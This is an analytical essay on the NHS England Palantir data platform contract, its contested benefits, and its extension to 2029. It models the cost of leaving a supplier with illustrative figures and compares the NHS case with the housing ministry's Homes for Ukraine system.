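According to Parallel Parliament, 108 trusts had signed up by the end of March 2025 and 72 were using the platform. A year later, 117 of England's 134 acute hospital trusts were using it, against a contractual target of 100. In June 2026, the health minister Preet Kaur Gill told MPs that 170 trusts had signed up and 139 were live, out of about 205 including community and mental health trusts.

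Rob Thompson, the health department's chief digital officer, took these numbers as a sign that hospitals want the platform. But in its October 2025 planning guidance, NHS England had told trusts they "should" adopt it. Officials said they had since clarified that this was not an order and that trusts with better tools could keep them. A hospital manager who had read only the original guidance might well have signed up without much enthusiasm.

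The government also credits the platform with large benefits. According to Parallel Parliament, ministers say that more than 100,000 additional patients have had operations, partly because hospitals used their theatres more fully, and that discharge delays have fallen by 14% for patients who stay longer than a week. Official data published in August 2025 put the projected benefits at £777 million.

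These figures compare hospitals before and after they adopted the platform. NHS England concedes in its notes on method, quoted by the campaign group Foxglove, that "we cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect". Hospitals were recovering from the pandemic in the same years and would probably have done more operations anyway. Foxglove found that a third of the trusts using the tools were performing fewer operations than before, but this is also a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show that the platform did harm.

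Hennessy explained to MPs how the length of a waiting list can mislead. Software can quickly find people on the list who have died or already had their treatment. Removing them shortens the list, but the remaining patients are not necessarily seen any sooner. Measuring the platform's effect would require an estimate of what similar hospitals would have achieved without it. NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation from a team at Imperial College London, but the final report is not due until 2029.

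### The decision to stay until 2029

On 3 June 2026, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to use the 2027 break clause in the Palantir contract and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier, according to the committee's summary of its report, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). The MPs also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

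Later that month Hennessy gave the health committee some evidence that alternatives exist. He said his care board's own system could match anything Palantir's could do for it, and also included family doctors' records, which patients had been persuaded to trust it with. But a care board mostly plans services, while a hospital needs tools to run its wards and theatres from hour to hour. Greater Manchester's hospitals use the Palantir platform for some of this work.

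Ministers concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith announced that the contract would run until March 2029. The government will start a new tender in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (quoted in *UK to end Palantir's NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*, Stan, 2026). He did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

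The government reportedly reasoned, in part, that nobody could replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, a post for Foxglove, replies that no replacement was needed that soon, because the contract requires the company to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If that is right, the NHS could have ended the contract in March 2027 and still kept the software running until March 2029, the date ministers chose. Ending the contract would also have given the NHS a firm reason to start the tender at once.

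The officials' best counterargument is that an organisation preparing to leave a platform has to stop improving it. Thompson told MPs that "the benefits will stop as we exit", since developers would have to freeze the old system while the new one caught up. A freeze would matter in an outbreak, because the NHS has used the platform to set up vaccination programmes within weeks, including one for meningitis B.

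The new timetable doesn't avoid this problem. An 18-month tender starting in July 2027 would produce a winner in January 2029, two months before the contract ends. If it started in October, it would finish a month after the contract ends. Thompson said changing systems usually takes one to three years, though some of that can overlap with the tender. The NHS may therefore need the 24 months of support after all, which would keep Palantir's software in use until March 2031, when the original seven-year term would have ended. Imperial's final report may also come too late to help choose the next supplier.

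The Doctors' Association UK wants the NHS to write an exit plan now, before it picks a replacement (*Palantir*, 2026). Thompson said officials can't properly assess the risks until they know who has won. He is right about the technical details, but the NHS could already list every function that hospitals rely on and work out which of them use Palantir's own tools. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) gives January as the start of the transition, which would be a sensible time to begin that list. Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026) quotes an email in which Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs the company would use this period "to better position itself for future contracts".

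### When leaving pays

Let S be the yearly saving from a new system and T the number of years for which the agency will still need one. Against this saving, the agency has to set the cost of rebuilding the software (R), moving the data (D) and running both systems during the changeover (P). There is also a chance q that the move fails, at a cost of L. Leaving pays when

S × T > R + D + P + qL.

The table applies this test to a small system for one scheme and a large health platform. The figures are illustrative, but two are based on real ones. Tom Bartlett, a former NHS England official, says in *Inside FDP* that he led a 150-person team that built the NHS platform. At an assumed £100,000 per person per year, a team of that size would cost £30 million over two years. A contract worth £330 million over seven years averages £47 million a year, so paying the old supplier for an extra 18 months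 would cost about £70 million.

| Illustrative figures | Small system | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving × remaining years | £3m × 4 = £12m | £15m × 10 = £150m |
| Rebuilding | £4m | £30m |
| Data migration | £1m | £30m |
| Running both systems | £2m | £70m |
| Expected cost of failure | 10% of £10m = £1m | 10% of £600m = £60m |
| Total cost of leaving | £8m | £190m |
| Result | Leave | Stay |

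The small system's owner should leave only if it will need the system for more than about two years and eight months. This may help explain why the housing ministry stayed in 2023. If officials expected at the time that the scheme would wind down within two years, they were right not to pay for a move. They were also comparing Palantir with another outside supplier, whose profit would have reduced the saving.

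The test also shows how much a supplier can overcharge. The large platform's owner would lose money by leaving unless it saved more than £19 million a year (£190 million divided by ten). A supplier that knows this can charge almost £19 million a year more than a competitor and still keep the customer.

Ministers might decide that public trust or independence from an American company justifies leaving even at a net cost. In the large example, leaving would cost £40 million more than it saved, so they would have to value those benefits at £40 million or more.

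### How each new function makes leaving harder

A function can be expensive to move to another platform even if it was cheap to add. The agency has to rebuild it, transfer its data, retrain its users and test it again. Suppose each new function adds £1.5 million to the small system's exit cost. After three additions, leaving would cost £12.5 million and save £12 million, so the agency would no longer save money overall by leaving.

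New functions can also increase the saving from leaving if the supplier charges for them. If each one adds £200,000 to the yearly saving, or £800,000 over four years, the owner should still leave after five additions but not after six. Leaving eventually stops being worthwhile, only later than if the saving had stayed fixed. No official has to decide to become dependent on the supplier, since each of the six requests can be reasonable by itself.

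The expected loss from moving to a new supplier can grow faster than the number of functions, because the functions rely on a common data model. Suppose moving each function carries an independent 2% chance of breaking that model, and a break costs £1 million for every function that relies on it. With one function, the expected loss is £20,000. With ten, the chance of a break is about 18% and a break costs £10 million, so the expected loss is £1.83 million, more than 90 times as much. Moving functions in stages would reduce this risk, but the agency would have to pay for both systems for longer.

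Before approving a new function, an agency could require whoever requested it to estimate the cost of moving it to another supplier. The agency would add each estimate to a running total, so officials would have an estimate of the cost of leaving before they had to decide whether to use a break clause.

### Whether AI coding tools make leaving cheaper

AI has made it much easier to copy software. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to recreate the source code of commercial video games, and that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had appeared. A government could use the same tools to build its own platform, but it would need to avoid the copyright problems that such clones raise.

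Rebuilding is the cost these tools reduce most. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that recreating a game suits AI because a program can automatically check the copy against the original. An agency can make a similar check by running the same records through both systems and comparing the results. But it can only do this while it still has the old system, and a perfect copy would also reproduce the old system's mistakes.

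AI can also write the programs that move the data and flag records that look wrong. It can't always work out what a clerk meant by an ambiguous entry, so someone has to find out before a safeguarding check is missed. How long both systems must run depends partly on training and on how long staff take to trust the new one. A hospital would be wise to keep the old system running through a busy winter, even if engineers finish the replacement quickly.

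More automatic testing should catch more faults, but a team that doesn't understand its AI-written code may struggle to fix it when it fails overnight. The harm from a failure, such as a cancelled operation, is the same whoever wrote the software.

If AI made rebuilding free and changed nothing else, the small system's exit cost would halve to £4 million, and leaving would pay for itself after 16 months. The large platform's exit cost would fall only from £190 million to £160 million, so its owner should still stay with its supplier. With these figures, AI helps most where leaving was already fairly easy. It could still help the large platform's owner indirectly, because a supplier facing cheaper rivals may have to lower its price.

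AI coding also makes it cheaper to add functions to the existing platform. An agency that used AI coding to build twenty new applications on Foundry could find it harder to leave, even if each application had become cheaper to move.

### Why the two cases ended differently

The most plausible explanation is size. Homes for Ukraine had one main purpose, and one ministry could decide to leave. The NHS platform supports many kinds of work in well over a hundred trusts, all of which would have to retrain their staff. Although a failure in the Ukraine system could have put vulnerable people at risk, one in the NHS platform could disrupt surgery across the country.

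The ministry also had the right staff. Its team had run the scheme for three years and has stayed together to improve the new system. The NHS has skilled engineers too, but officials admitted in June that the care boards and NHS England were shrinking. An organisation that loses the people who understand its system will find it harder to replace that system or even supervise a new supplier.

Contract length may also have mattered. The housing ministry's paid contracts each lasted a year, so officials had to consider every year whether to stay. The NHS first had to consider this after three years, when most hospitals had already adopted the platform. But a short contract did not help the ministry in 2023, when it had neither a replacement nor enough time to build one.

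The difference between the outcomes may also be temporary. The housing ministry first looked at leaving in 2023, decided against it and left two years later. The NHS looked at leaving in 2026, decided against it and has set a date in 2029. If it keeps to that date, the two cases will look much more alike.

Two cases can't establish which of these explanations is right, because the systems differ in all these ways. The cases are also poor evidence about whether free trials work. Tech Policy Press' *Palantir’s UK troubles expose the limits of free tech deals* treats the loss of Homes for Ukraine as a warning to companies that give software away, but the NHS contract could suggest that the strategy works well. Both systems also began in an emergency, so nobody can separate the effect of the low price from the effect of the rush. A better test would compare many systems that started free with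 similar ones that started at full price, and count how many customers had left after five years.

### New uses after the supplier has gone

The housing ministry now has a general system for sharing sensitive records, called Share, and the team that runs it, MHCLG Digital, invites colleagues across government to get in touch if they want to use it in their own services. This could save other departments from building their own. But the ministry's software can take on new functions as easily as Palantir's could, and Ukrainian families gave their details to find somewhere to live. If the team behind another service wants those records as well as the software, somebody will have to decide openly whether it may have them.
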